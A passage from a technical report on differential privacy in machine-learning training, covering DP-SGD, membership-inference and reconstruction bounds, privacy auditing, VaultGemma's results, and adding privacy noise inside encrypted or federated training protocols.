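true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Applying the same inequality to the models for which the attacker says "not a member" gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large. The table combines both limits for δ close to zero.

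| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% | Largest share of members caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1 or 2, a patient can plausibly deny having taken part. At ε = 8, the guarantee alone puts almost no limit on what an attacker can infer about membership. The LiRA attack identified 8.4% of the members of a standard image dataset at a 0.1% false positive rate, which would be impossible with ε below about 4.4.

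### Why a large ε can still protect the contents of a record

To reconstruct a record, an attacker has to pick the right one from many possibilities, and e^ε has to make up for all of them. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved one limit that covers all three kinds of attack in the title. If b is the attacker's best chance of success before seeing θ, the chance afterwards is at most the smaller of

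e^ε · b + δ  and  1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − b)

The attacker may know every other record, as in the worst case considered earlier.

Suppose a record consists of two measurements between 0 and 1, with two decimals each, and a diagnosis with two possible values. That makes 101 × 101 × 2 = 20,402 possible records. If all are equally likely, a blind guess is right 0.005% of the time. Seeing θ can raise this to at most 0.04% at ε = 2 and 15% at ε = 8. If a record instead had nine attributes, each with ten equally likely values, there would be a billion possible records, and the limit even at ε = 8 would be about three in a million.

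The protection depends on what the attacker already knows. If the company has narrowed a record down to ten candidates, b is 10%, and ε = 8 gives no meaningful limit. If the company wants only the diagnosis and 70% of patients are healthy, guessing "healthy" is already right 70% of the time. The limit on its success rate is then 89% at ε = 1 and 99.99% at ε = 8.

These figures are also pessimistic for many real algorithms. An algorithm that meets the definition for one pair (ε, δ) also meets it for a whole curve of pairs, with a smaller ε wherever δ is larger. Kulynych and colleagues use the whole curve to analyze the state-level results of the 2020 US census, which satisfy the definition with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Their analysis allows an attacker's success rate to rise by at most 52 percentage points, whereas a standard analysis allows more than 99. For a disease that affects one person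 in 10,000, they put the rise at under 0.001 points, although the simple formula above would give no limit.

This method reaches a given level of risk with about 20% less noise. In one text classification task, this raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

### Training with noise, step by step

Models are usually trained under differential privacy with DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. It assumes that somebody the clinics trust adds the noise. Each step works as follows.

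1. Put each record into the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient of each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient: if it is longer than a fixed bound C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and update θ as usual.

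The noise must be large enough to hide the largest contribution any record could make. Nobody has a usable formula for that maximum in a neural network, so DP-SGD has to impose a limit by clipping each record's gradient.

The first patient in this report had the gradient (−0.18, −0.24), with length 0.30. If C is 0.10, clipping shrinks it to (−0.06, −0.08). The ratio of the two entries is still 3 to 4, so clipping alone does not hide the patient's age and weight. With σ = 1, the trainer adds noise of typical size 0.10 to each entry. A draw of (0.13, −0.05) gives (0.07, −0.13), where the first entry has the wrong sign.

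An update this noisy is useless for training too, so DP-SGD needs large batches. If 10,000 patients have similar gradients, their clipped gradients add up to a vector of length up to 1,000, while the noise in each entry still has a typical size of 0.10. The sum then reveals the pattern the patients share, while the noise hides each patient's contribution. Clipping requires a separate gradient for each patient, which takes extra memory and time. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, note that even fast clipping methods need extra memory that becomes prohibitive as language models get wider and read longer texts.

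The last task is to account for all the steps together. Simply adding up the ε of a thousand steps gives a valid but needlessly large total. Accounting software instead adds up a different measure of how far apart the two output distributions are, the Rényi divergence, and converts the total into ε at the end. If every record takes part in every step, T steps satisfy the definition with

ε = aT / (2σ²) + ln(1/δ) / (a − 1)

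for any a greater than 1, and the trainer can use whichever a gives the smallest result. With T = 1,000, σ = 50 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best choice is about 8.6 and ε is about 3.2. Four times as many steps give about 6.9, a little over twice as much.

Random batches reduce ε further, because each record influences only some of the steps. With them, ε is roughly q√(T ln(1/δ)) / σ, so it shrinks in proportion to q. This reduction holds only if the observer does not know which records were in each batch. In Heda, the company picks the records, so the clinics could not rely on random batches for extra privacy against the company.

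For reconstruction, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give a limit that uses T and σ directly. When every record takes part in every step, the chance of success is at most

exp(−(√ln(1/b) − √(T / (2σ²)))²)

as long as the first root is larger than the second. In the 1,000-step run above, an attacker choosing among the 20,402 possible records would succeed at most about once in 1,500 attempts. The simple formula with ε = 3.2 allows about one in 800. Hayes and colleagues also found that DP-SGD runs with the same ε but different settings can differ significantly in how well reconstruction works, so ε alone is a poor guide to that risk.

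### Every update, or only the final model

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes the usual analysis, which treats each step as a game. A challenger runs one step on one of two neighbouring datasets and releases the noisy update. The adversary knows both datasets, q and σ, and must guess which dataset the challenger used. The accounting then combines all the steps, so the resulting ε holds for an observer who sees every noisy update.

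This suits the company in Heda or Pencil, which receives the whole trajectory of θ. The final ε already accounts for everything the company sees, as long as it sees only the noisy updates. If it gets even one update before noise is added, it can again learn about the training data by subtracting and dividing.

A company that receives only the final θ gets the same guarantee, since θ is computed from the noisy updates. Whether a stronger guarantee is justified depends on the model. If a record is used only in the first of 1,000 steps, the other 999 steps each add fresh noise on top of its contribution. If those steps don't magnify the contribution, the combined noise hiding it is about 32 times as wide as the noise of a single step. A record used only in the last step doesn't get this benefit.

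Later steps don't magnify small differences if the training error is a smooth, convex function of θ and the steps are small enough. Convex means roughly that the error is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) reviews earlier proofs for such functions. Feldman and colleagues showed in 2018 that withholding the intermediate models significantly improves privacy. In 2022 Altschuler and Talwar proved that, if θ also has to stay within a bounded region, the privacy loss stops growing after an initial phase, whereas under the usual accounting it grows with every step.

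Logistic regression, one of Heda's models, can meet these conditions. Heda's support vector machine doesn't quite meet them, because its error function has a kink at the margin. For linear regression, *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) gives formulas for the privacy loss from releasing the last θ, several intermediate versions, or their average. A designer could use these formulas to decide how many versions the company may see.

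The loss function of a neural network is generally not convex, and two nearly identical versions of the model can drift far apart during training. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) cites papers whose titles seem to conflict on whether hiding the intermediate versions still improves privacy, but their results are compatible. *It's Our Loss* reports no gain in privacy for non-convex functions, using a function built to carry early information through to the final model. Other papers report that the privacy loss may level off even without convexity, but they add conditions, such as keeping θ within bounds. A trainer who hasn't checked such conditions can't claim a smaller ε for a neural network merely because the intermediate versions stay secret.

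Attacks suggest that keeping the noisy gradients secret still helps a good deal against reconstruction. Hayes and colleagues attacked image classifiers trained with DP-SGD, giving the attacker every record but one. When ε was large, an attack using the noisy gradients from every step beat an attack on the final θ by orders of magnitude. Even the stronger attack only began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for small photographs. These results are averages for attackers with little prior knowledge of the missing record, so they don't carry over to a company with a shortlist of candidates.

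### Testing the guarantee by attack

A proven ε is an upper limit on leakage, and the true leakage could be smaller. To find out how much smaller, auditors attack the algorithm. They train many models, half with a planted record called a canary and half without, and try to tell the two groups apart by each model's error on the canary. A mislabelled record makes a good canary because a model is unlikely to predict the wrong label unless it has memorised the record.

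If the auditors detect the canary in 20% of the runs that contained it and raise a false alarm in 1% of the others, then e^ε must be at least 20, so ε is at least about 3. That would refute a claim of ε = 2. In practice, the auditors need many runs to account for chance.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, call the auditing results for DP-SGD surprisingly pessimistic. Auditors have come within about 30% of the proven ε in a broad range of settings, first by controlling the canary's gradient directly and more recently with access to only the final model. For worst-case membership inference, the proven ε is therefore close to the actual leakage. In real deployments, attackers usually can't plant gradients, and the leakage may be lower.

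Modi and colleagues also propose a way to reduce the leakage that audits detect. Their method periodically drops the records with the most suspicious scores during training, for instance those with the largest gradients or with labels the model finds implausible. They prove that this leaves the theoretical ε unchanged. In audits with planted pictures and access to the final model, the measured ε fell to around zero in some tests, with a negligible loss of accuracy. They say that either the true leakage has fallen or existing audits fail to detect some of it. In a clinic, the filter may drop patients with rare conditions, because they can look like outliers. In their tests, the effect on minority groups was mild if the groups were large enough or the filter dropped few records.

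Low measurements are common when the canary and the attack are less extreme. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses private data to choose how to combine public datasets for pre-training. Across 14 medical-imaging tasks with a claimed ε of 1, the audit measured an ε of at most 0.131. These measurements are lower bounds, so the true ε could be higher.

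### What the noise costs

A 2022 summary cited by Modi and colleagues put the best accuracy on small photographs at about 60% with ε around 1. Getting above 80% took an ε of about 8. Ordinary training exceeds 99%. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis, 2026) reports that, on one set of sensor readings, noise reduced a small network's accuracy by up to 18% and a larger network's by up to 35%. A larger network has more parameters, and each receives noise.

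The largest test so far with published weights is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch. Because the batches were so large, a noise level σ of 0.61 was enough. The noise per parameter in the average gradient was about a millionth of the clipping bound.

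The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. The first three rows come from Google's report. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). In that study, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had each model write encyclopedia articles and measured the percentage of factual claims that the corresponding real articles supported.

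| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Supported claims, articles about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Supported claims, science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google's researchers describe the model as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier, but they could detect no memorisation in it. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million passages from the training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50, exactly or nearly so. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested this way repeated some passages.

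Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On articles about recent AI products, 32.9% of the model's claims were correct before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. At ε = 8, the model had therefore learned nothing measurable about these products, but it still made claims about them, many of them false.

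In a further experiment they taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, over 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, the model learned a fact only if it occurred at least 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or less, it learned none of them. As described, the whole dataset had only 580 sentences, which is a very hard case for DP-SGD because a dataset of millions would dilute the noise much more. But some fine-tuning datasets are small, and a company that fine-tunes on a few hundred patients' letters would be close to this case.

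Public data can recover some of the lost accuracy. A model that has already learned general patterns from public pictures or text has less to learn from the private records, so training needs fewer noisy steps. The guarantee then covers only the private records. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the model still contains anything it memorised from its public pre-training data.

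### What a small ε doesn't cover

Differential privacy doesn't hide facts about a whole dataset. In the tests of property inference, the curious partner had to tell whether a third or two thirds of the other clinic's patients were women. For a clinic with 900 patients, those cases differ in 300 people. At ε = 1, the guarantee for a group that size allows the probability of an output to differ between the two cases by a factor of at least e^300, which is effectively no limit. A model too noisy to reflect such a difference would not be much use.

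The definition protects one record, and one patient may have many. If a patient has ten visits, each recorded separately with ε = 1, the limit for that patient is a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The VaultGemma guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, a few pages of text. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the accounting treats repeated sequences as separate records. With ε = 2, the factor for a sequence that occurs seven times could reach e^14, about 1.2 million.

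The remedy is to define neighbouring datasets by person, so that one lacks all of a patient's records, and to clip each patient's total contribution instead of each visit's. Kulynych and colleagues treat this as a requirement for any meaningful notion of training data privacy. It is harder when a patient has attended several clinics, because the clinics would have to recognise the same person without sharing their files.

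A guarantee can also fail because the program differs from the one in the proof. Many trainers shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches because this runs faster, but compute ε with a formula for batches that include each record independently. Modi and colleagues call this a common practice and note that the theorem behind the formula doesn't formally apply to it. The true ε may be larger than the one reported. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement describes switching from uniform batches to independent sampling, then padding or trimming the batches to a fixed size, with privacy accounting that allows for these changes.

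Other steps of a project may use the data without any noise. Sinha and colleagues reused an existing tokenizer, the program that splits text into word fragments, and state that it was not built privately. If a trainer runs DP-SGD twenty times on the clinics' records to find good settings and reports only the ε of the best run, that figure leaves out the privacy loss from the other nineteen runs, which also influenced the choice. An audit of the final model may well miss this loss, because it tests how strongly one planted record shows in the result, while the settings depend on all the records.

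## Adding privacy noise inside encrypted training

DP-SGD assumes that a trusted party sees every patient's gradient, clips it and adds the noise. The clinic example has no such party, because nobody is allowed to see all the records.

If the clinics skipped the encryption and added noise separately, the result would be much less accurate. Suppose 100 clinics with 100 patients each want to publish how many of their 10,000 patients are ill, at ε = 1. A trusted collector would add noise of typical size 1.4 to the total. If every clinic adds that much noise to its own count, the errors combine to about 14. If the patients don't trust their clinics either and each randomises their own answer, the error is about 96.

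Encryption alone has the opposite problem, because it leaves the total exact. Secure computation does not restrict which function the parties compute, as *The power of synergy in differential privacy* (2019) notes, whereas differential privacy restricts the function without specifying it. A protocol that computes the noisy total and reveals nothing else combines the two, and it matches the collector's accuracy without needing a collector.

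Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy*, found 22 published designs that add privacy noise inside encrypted model training. Google uses the approach to train next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it to learn which scenes people often photograph. The designs differ mainly in who generates the noise.

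### Who draws the noise

If the company draws the noise and adds it to θ, it can also subtract the noise, so the patients are protected only from people to whom the company passes the model. Similarly, in many federated learning systems, the server receives the exact sum of the updates, adds noise, and sends the new θ to the next group of owners. Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou (2025) point out in *DMM* that the guarantee covers those owners but not the server.

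A separate helper can draw the noise, encrypt it and send it to the servers, provided that the helper never sees the noisy result. Capano and colleagues estimate that this adds about 10% to the running time of federated learning and almost nothing to that of training on encrypted data. But a helper who colludes with the company can reveal the noise, which the company can then subtract. Drynx makes this harder by secretly shuffling a list of encrypted noise values and having the servers use the first one. With 1,000 values, whoever drew them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing which one was used.

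Most commonly, each owner draws a share of the noise. The sum of independent normal draws is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances. If 100 owners each draw noise with variance σ²/100, the total noise has variance σ². Each owner adds its share to its update and encrypts the result, so the server learns only the noisy sum. In the earlier secure aggregation example, three clinics sent 5, 2 and −1. If they draw noise of 1, −2 and 3, the server learns 8 instead of 6.

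### Owners who drop out or collude

The first of those clinics knows its own noise, so if it sees the 8, it can subtract 1 and get 7. Only the other two clinics' noise still protects their patients.

Suppose 20 of 100 owners collude with the company and tell it their shares of the noise. The remaining noise has 80% of the intended variance and √0.8, or about 89%, of the intended standard deviation. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore rises by about 12% (1/0.89 ≈ 1.12). For a single release with normal noise, ε rises by about the same percentage, for example from 2 to 2.24. If the 20 owners instead drop out before sending anything, the noise shrinks by the same amount.

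The owners can allow for this in advance. If up to t of the n owners may collude, each should draw noise with variance

σ² / (n − t)

With n = 100 and t = 20, each owner adds noise with variance σ²/80. The 80 honest owners together then supply the full σ². If nobody cheats, the total variance is 1.25σ², so the standard deviation of the noise is about 12% larger than necessary. To allow for ten dropouts as well, each owner adds noise with variance σ²/70.

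This precaution requires little extra noise against a colluding minority, but guarding against a large majority can require enough to severely reduce accuracy. To withstand collusion by 99 of 100 owners, each owner has to draw the full σ², which makes the total noise ten times as wide. In Capano and colleagues' experiments, protecting against collusion by all owners but one reduced accuracy by up to 70 percentage points. Most of the federated designs they reviewed that add noise to gradients don't account for collusion.

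Owners can also add noise without knowing its value. In some protocols, each owner receives several encrypted noise values drawn by other owners and secretly picks one. The overhead grows with the number of values each owner receives, and so far designers have used this method only to add noise once, to a finished model.

Secure aggregation works on whole numbers, so the noise must be whole numbers too. Adding samples from the usual discrete version of the normal distribution doesn't give exactly the same type of distribution. Capano and colleagues prefer Skellam noise, the difference between two Poisson-distributed counts, because adding Skellam noise together gives Skellam noise. Bienstock and colleagues chose the discrete normal distribution because Skellam noise did noticeably worse in their preliminary tests.

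### Noise that nobody knows

If two or more servers compute on shares, they can draw the noise inside the protocol. Each contributes random bits, and the combined bits are random as long as one server is honest. From two uniform random numbers u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1, the servers compute

r = √(−2 ln u₁) · cos(2πu₂)

which follows the standard normal distribution. They work on shares throughout, so none of them learns r. They multiply it by the required noise level s, add it to the result and reveal only the sum. Colluding data owners can't remove any of this noise.

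Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, showed that multiplying the noise r by s can destroy the privacy guarantee. Suppose the servers keep two decimals and s is 10. Then r is a multiple of 0.01, and the scaled noise is a multiple of 0.10. Let the true result be 0.52 with a certain patient and 0.53 without. If r is −0.37, the scaled noise is −3.70 and the servers release −3.18. Adding a multiple of 0.10 to 0.53 cannot give −3.18, so anyone who knows s can rule out 0.53 and conclude that the patient took part. Wider noise makes this worse because the possible values lie further apart.

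Fu and Wang attacked two published systems, Orchard and DP-BREM⁺, the latter for federated learning. For any s of 2 or more, they could almost always tell which of two datasets had produced the output. They list four more designs with the same flaw. Such a protocol can have a valid simulation proof because it does compute the specified arithmetic, but that arithmetic isn't differentially private when numbers have a fixed number of digits.

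One repair is to round the true result to multiples of 0.10 as well, which loses precision. Another is to carry extra digits through the whole calculation, which slows sampling further. When Fu and Wang ran the flawed method between two servers with a network delay of 100 milliseconds, it already took about 61 seconds to generate one normally distributed value. They instead draw a whole number directly from a discrete distribution, by tossing many secret biased coins at once, and then place the decimal point. This leaves no gaps, and it ran at least 190 times faster than the flawed method.

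### What the combination costs

Capano and colleagues timed one training batch for a three-layer network with about 90,000 parameters, on a fast local network. In the federated version, 100 owners computed their own gradients, with batches of 60 records. In the outsourced version, two servers computed everything on shares, with a batch of 500 records. All times are in seconds.

| Training method | Federated | Outsourced to two servers |
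|---|---|---|
| No noise, records processed in groups | 0.19 | 6.5 |
| No noise, one record at a time | 0.22 | 628 |
| Clipping, with separately drawn noise shares | 0.25 | 1,237 |
| Clipping, with noise drawn inside the protocol | 3.11 | 1,239 |

Drawing the noise jointly makes federated training about 12 times slower. It adds little to the running time of outsourced training, because clipping takes up most of it. To clip, the servers must compute a separate gradient for each record, and then its length, without seeing either. One pass through 60,000 records would take about 41 hours. In federated learning, each owner does the same work on its own unencrypted data in a fraction of a second.

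Owners can reduce the servers' work by doing part of it themselves. In one design that Capano and colleagues describe, the owners first use an existing model to turn their pictures into features. The servers then train only a logistic regression on those features, which is about 100 times faster than training a comparable network on the raw pictures.

None of the 22 designs protects all of one person's records together when servers train on pooled data, because the servers would have to match those records under encryption.

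### Pencil, where one owner adds all the noise

In Pencil, each training step involves the company and one data owner, who may add noise to the update before the company reads it. Liu and colleagues give the noise this variance:

σ²C²/B

Here B is the batch size and C is an estimate of the longest gradient that a single record can produce. Each owner adds all the noise for its own records, so the other owners can't weaken it by colluding with the company. This also means the owners can't split the noise among themselves, as they can with secure aggregation.

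The owner has only a random-looking share of each gradient, so it can't measure the gradient's length or clip it. Liu and colleagues estimated the length bound C as 8 for their test models and expect the noise may be slightly higher than with clipping. A more serious problem is that an unusual patient could produce a gradient longer than the estimate, and the stated ε would then not hold for that patient. Letting the company compute the length under encryption would solve this, but they leave it to future work because of the overhead.

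In the experiments, a small network was trained from scratch and a classifier was trained on top of a pre-trained network, using ten passes over small photographs from CIFAR-10.

| σ | Reported ε, at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Accuracy, small network | Accuracy, pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.005 | 114 | 71.2% | 89.7% |
| 0.01 | 57 | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| 0.02 | 28.5 | 68.9% | 88.5% |
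| 0.05 | 11.4 | 57.0% | 85.2% |

Liu and colleagues recommend σ = 0.01, which corresponds to ε = 57. At that ε, the definition allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10²⁴, so it guarantees practically no privacy. The ε value is also doubtful, because the formula used to calculate it applies only if ε is below c₁B²T/N², where T is the number of steps, N is the number of records and c₁ is a constant that they don't specify. In these tests B²T/N² is about 0.013, so c₁ would have to be above 4,000 for the formula to apply.

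The evidence for protection at σ = 0.01 therefore comes from their attack experiments. They reconstructed pictures from the small network's updates by searching for an input with a matching gradient, using batches of one picture to favour the attacker. With σ = 0.01, the reconstructions were unrecognisable. A variant that penalises noisy pictures produced smooth but equally unrecognisable ones. These tests don't cover membership inference or networks whose first layer is fully connected, where each active neuron would give the company another noisy copy of the record to average.

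In Pencil's simulation proof, the company's view contains its own parameters, every update to the weights and biases, and its random-looking shares of the values inside each layer. The simulator replaces the owner's encrypted messages with encryptions of zeros and reproduces the updates exactly, including any noise. The company therefore learns nothing from the messages beyond the noisy updates, and a sound ε for those updates would cover everything it sees. This conclusion doesn't apply to Pencil's faster version, which has no simulation proof.

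### Reusing noise from one round to the next

In federated learning, fresh noise in every round accumulates in θ. Suppose training takes 1,024 rounds and each owner takes part in one. If each round adds noise of variance σ², θ ends up with noise of variance 1,024σ².

A trusted server can reduce the noise in θ by drawing noise for blocks of rounds, with one value for each single round, each pair, each group of four, and so on up to all 1,024. Any running total then needs at most ten blocks. For example, the total for rounds 1 to 7 uses the blocks for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7. Each owner's update now counts in 11 blocks, so the noise for each block needs 11 times the variance. The variance of the noise in θ never exceeds 110σ², which makes the noise about a third as wide as before.

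This is a simple case of the matrix mechanism. Let X list the summed updates of each round, and let A be the table of ones and zeros that turns them into running totals. The server splits A into a product BC and releases

B(CX + Z) = AX + BZ

where Z is fresh noise. It chooses B and C to keep the noise term BZ small for a given ε.

Without a trusted server, the owners have to keep the old noise secret and reuse it later, even though the phones that drew it may have gone offline. Bienstock and colleagues solve this in their distributed matrix mechanism. The owners in one round split their updates and noise into secret shares and distribute them among themselves. They combine the shares so that the server learns only the noisy total, then split their shares of the noise again and pass them to the owners in the next round. A naive version of this handover sends a huge amount of data, because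 with 64 owners in a round, each owner has to split every share 64 ways. Their protocol reduces the amount by packing many secrets into each share.

They calculated how much data each owner would send per round for a model that predicts the next word in posts from a programming website.

| How the noise is reused | Naive handover | Packed handover | Ordinary secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
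| Most accurate choice of B and C | 2.13 TB | 4.68 GB | 16.2 MB |
| Blocks of rounds | 11.4 GB | 25.1 MB | 16.2 MB |

The block method is the practical choice because it was only slightly less accurate than the best one. Its handover took each owner 0.4 seconds of computing per round. At the same ε, the mechanism was five to six percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method without a trusted server, and about four points more accurate on handwritten characters. On the next-word task, it came close to methods that give a trusted server the exact sums.

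Owners who cheat can distort the total only by an amount that doesn't depend on anyone else's data. The overhead figures assume that fewer than a third of the owners in a round collude or drop out, but the privacy theorem assumes that the noise of every owner in the round counts. If nearly a third of them tell the server their noise, the earlier arithmetic suggests that ε would be about 22% higher, so a careful designer would add more noise.

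### The guarantee for everything a party sees

Suppose a protocol has a simulation proof, and the output it specifies for the company is a differentially private θ. The company's view is indistinguishable from what a simulator makes out of the company's input and that θ. Whatever the simulator does with θ can't weaken the guarantee on θ, so the simulated view is differentially private as well. For any efficient test that the company runs on its real view, it follows that

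Pr[test says yes, with the patient] ≤ e^ε · Pr[test says yes, without the patient] + δ + a negligible amount

This is computational differential privacy, which Bienstock and colleagues credit to Mironov and colleagues (2009). *Inherit Differential Privacy in Distributed Setting* (2016) describes the protocol as inheriting the guarantee of the function it computes.

Researchers use two versions of the definition of computational differential privacy. The simulation-based version, which the argument above establishes, requires the real view to be indistinguishable from one that is differentially private even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The weaker version, which *Computationally Differentially Private Inner Product Protocols Imply Oblivious Transfer* (2025) uses, requires the differential privacy inequality to hold only for efficient tests. The simulation-based version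 implies the weaker one, but *Limits of Computational Differential Privacy* reports that nobody had shown that the weaker one implies the simulation-based one.

The argument holds only if the protocol draws the noise from the distribution in the privacy proof, at the precision the computer actually uses, and nobody who sees θ knows the noise. If parties pool their information, the bound must hold given everything they know, including their noise shares. A protocol proven secure only against semi-honest parties gives no assurance if an owner secretly sets its noise to zero.

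Everything a party receives has to be differentially private, not just θ. SecureML's servers, for example, see the exact size of the dataset. If neighbouring datasets differ by one added patient, the servers can tell them apart by size alone. The clinics can pad their data with dummy records up to a fixed size, or they can define neighbours as datasets that differ by swapping one record for another. Under the second option, the guarantee hides what a patient's record contains, but not how many patients there are.

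The extra term stays negligible only while the encryption holds. The ε on θ doesn't depend on the encryption, provided the noise was truly random, so even if the encryption were broken, a company that had kept only θ would face the same limit on what it could learn about the training data.

### A simulator that doesn't get the output

The usual simulator receives θ, so its existence doesn't limit what θ reveals. In 2011, Gehrke, Lui and Pass proposed zero-knowledge privacy, in which the simulator does not receive θ. It gets the attacker's background knowledge and some aggregate information about the other people in the dataset, for example the records of k people chosen at random, with the patient's own record blanked out. It must imitate whatever the attacker computes from the real output, with probabilities that match to within a factor of e^ε.

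This implies differential privacy because the same simulator has to approximate the output both with and without the patient's record, so the probability of any output can differ between the two cases by a factor of at most e^(2ε).

Zero-knowledge privacy is also stricter than differential privacy, which matters when people's records are related. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have an infection, and a community of 300 further patients either all have it or all don't. A differentially private count at ε = 0.1 has noise of typical size 14, so it clearly reveals whether the total is 500 or 800. Anyone who knows that a certain patient belongs to the community then learns that patient's status. A random sample of k = 100 records would contain about five infected patients in one case and eight in the other, too small a difference to tell the cases apart reliably. For this k, zero-knowledge privacy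 therefore requires the count to have noise of hundreds of patients.

The clinics could meet the definition by choosing k records at random and running differentially private training on only those. The simulator can do the same with its own sample, which differs from the real one in at most the patient's record. But no method that meets the definition can produce a model much better than k records allow. A company that wants to learn from all 10,000 patients must accept the weaker protection of differential privacy.

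### Answering queries without releasing θ

The clinics could also keep θ in secret shares permanently. The company would send an encrypted question about a new patient, and the servers would return only the prediction. This hides the training trajectory and θ itself, but each prediction is still an output computed from the patients' records.

A few answers can reveal a simple model's parameters θ. The linear model from the earlier example ended with θ = (0.512, 0.511). If the company asks about the measurements (1, 0), the answer is 0.512, and for (0, 1) it is 0.511. These two answers reveal the whole model, and two more after the next retraining reveal how it changed. Larger models take more questions, and an attacker usually ends up with an approximate copy. Trieu and colleagues compared ways of protecting a deployed model and concluded that encrypted computation needs additional controls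 on the answers to make this kind of copying harder. Encrypted answers were also about 1,000 times slower than answers from a model trained with noise. Membership inference attacks such as LiRA work from the answers, without a copy of the model.

*PRICURE* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021) adds noise to predictions. Several model owners, such as hospitals, split their trained models among servers that don't collude, and the client splits its query in the same way. An aggregator combines the predictions, adds noise and sends the result to the client. On a dataset of intensive-care patients, the noise reduced the accuracy of membership inference by up to 9%. But the aggregator sees the exact predictions, so it must be trusted. Generating the noise inside the protocol would remove that requirement.

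Adding noise to the answers also has a limit, because the privacy loss adds up with each answer. If each answer has ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a total of up to 100 for 1,000 answers, and a tighter analysis gives about 26 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The servers would have to stop answering at some point. If the clinics add the noise during training instead, the company can ask as many questions as it likes without any further loss of privacy.
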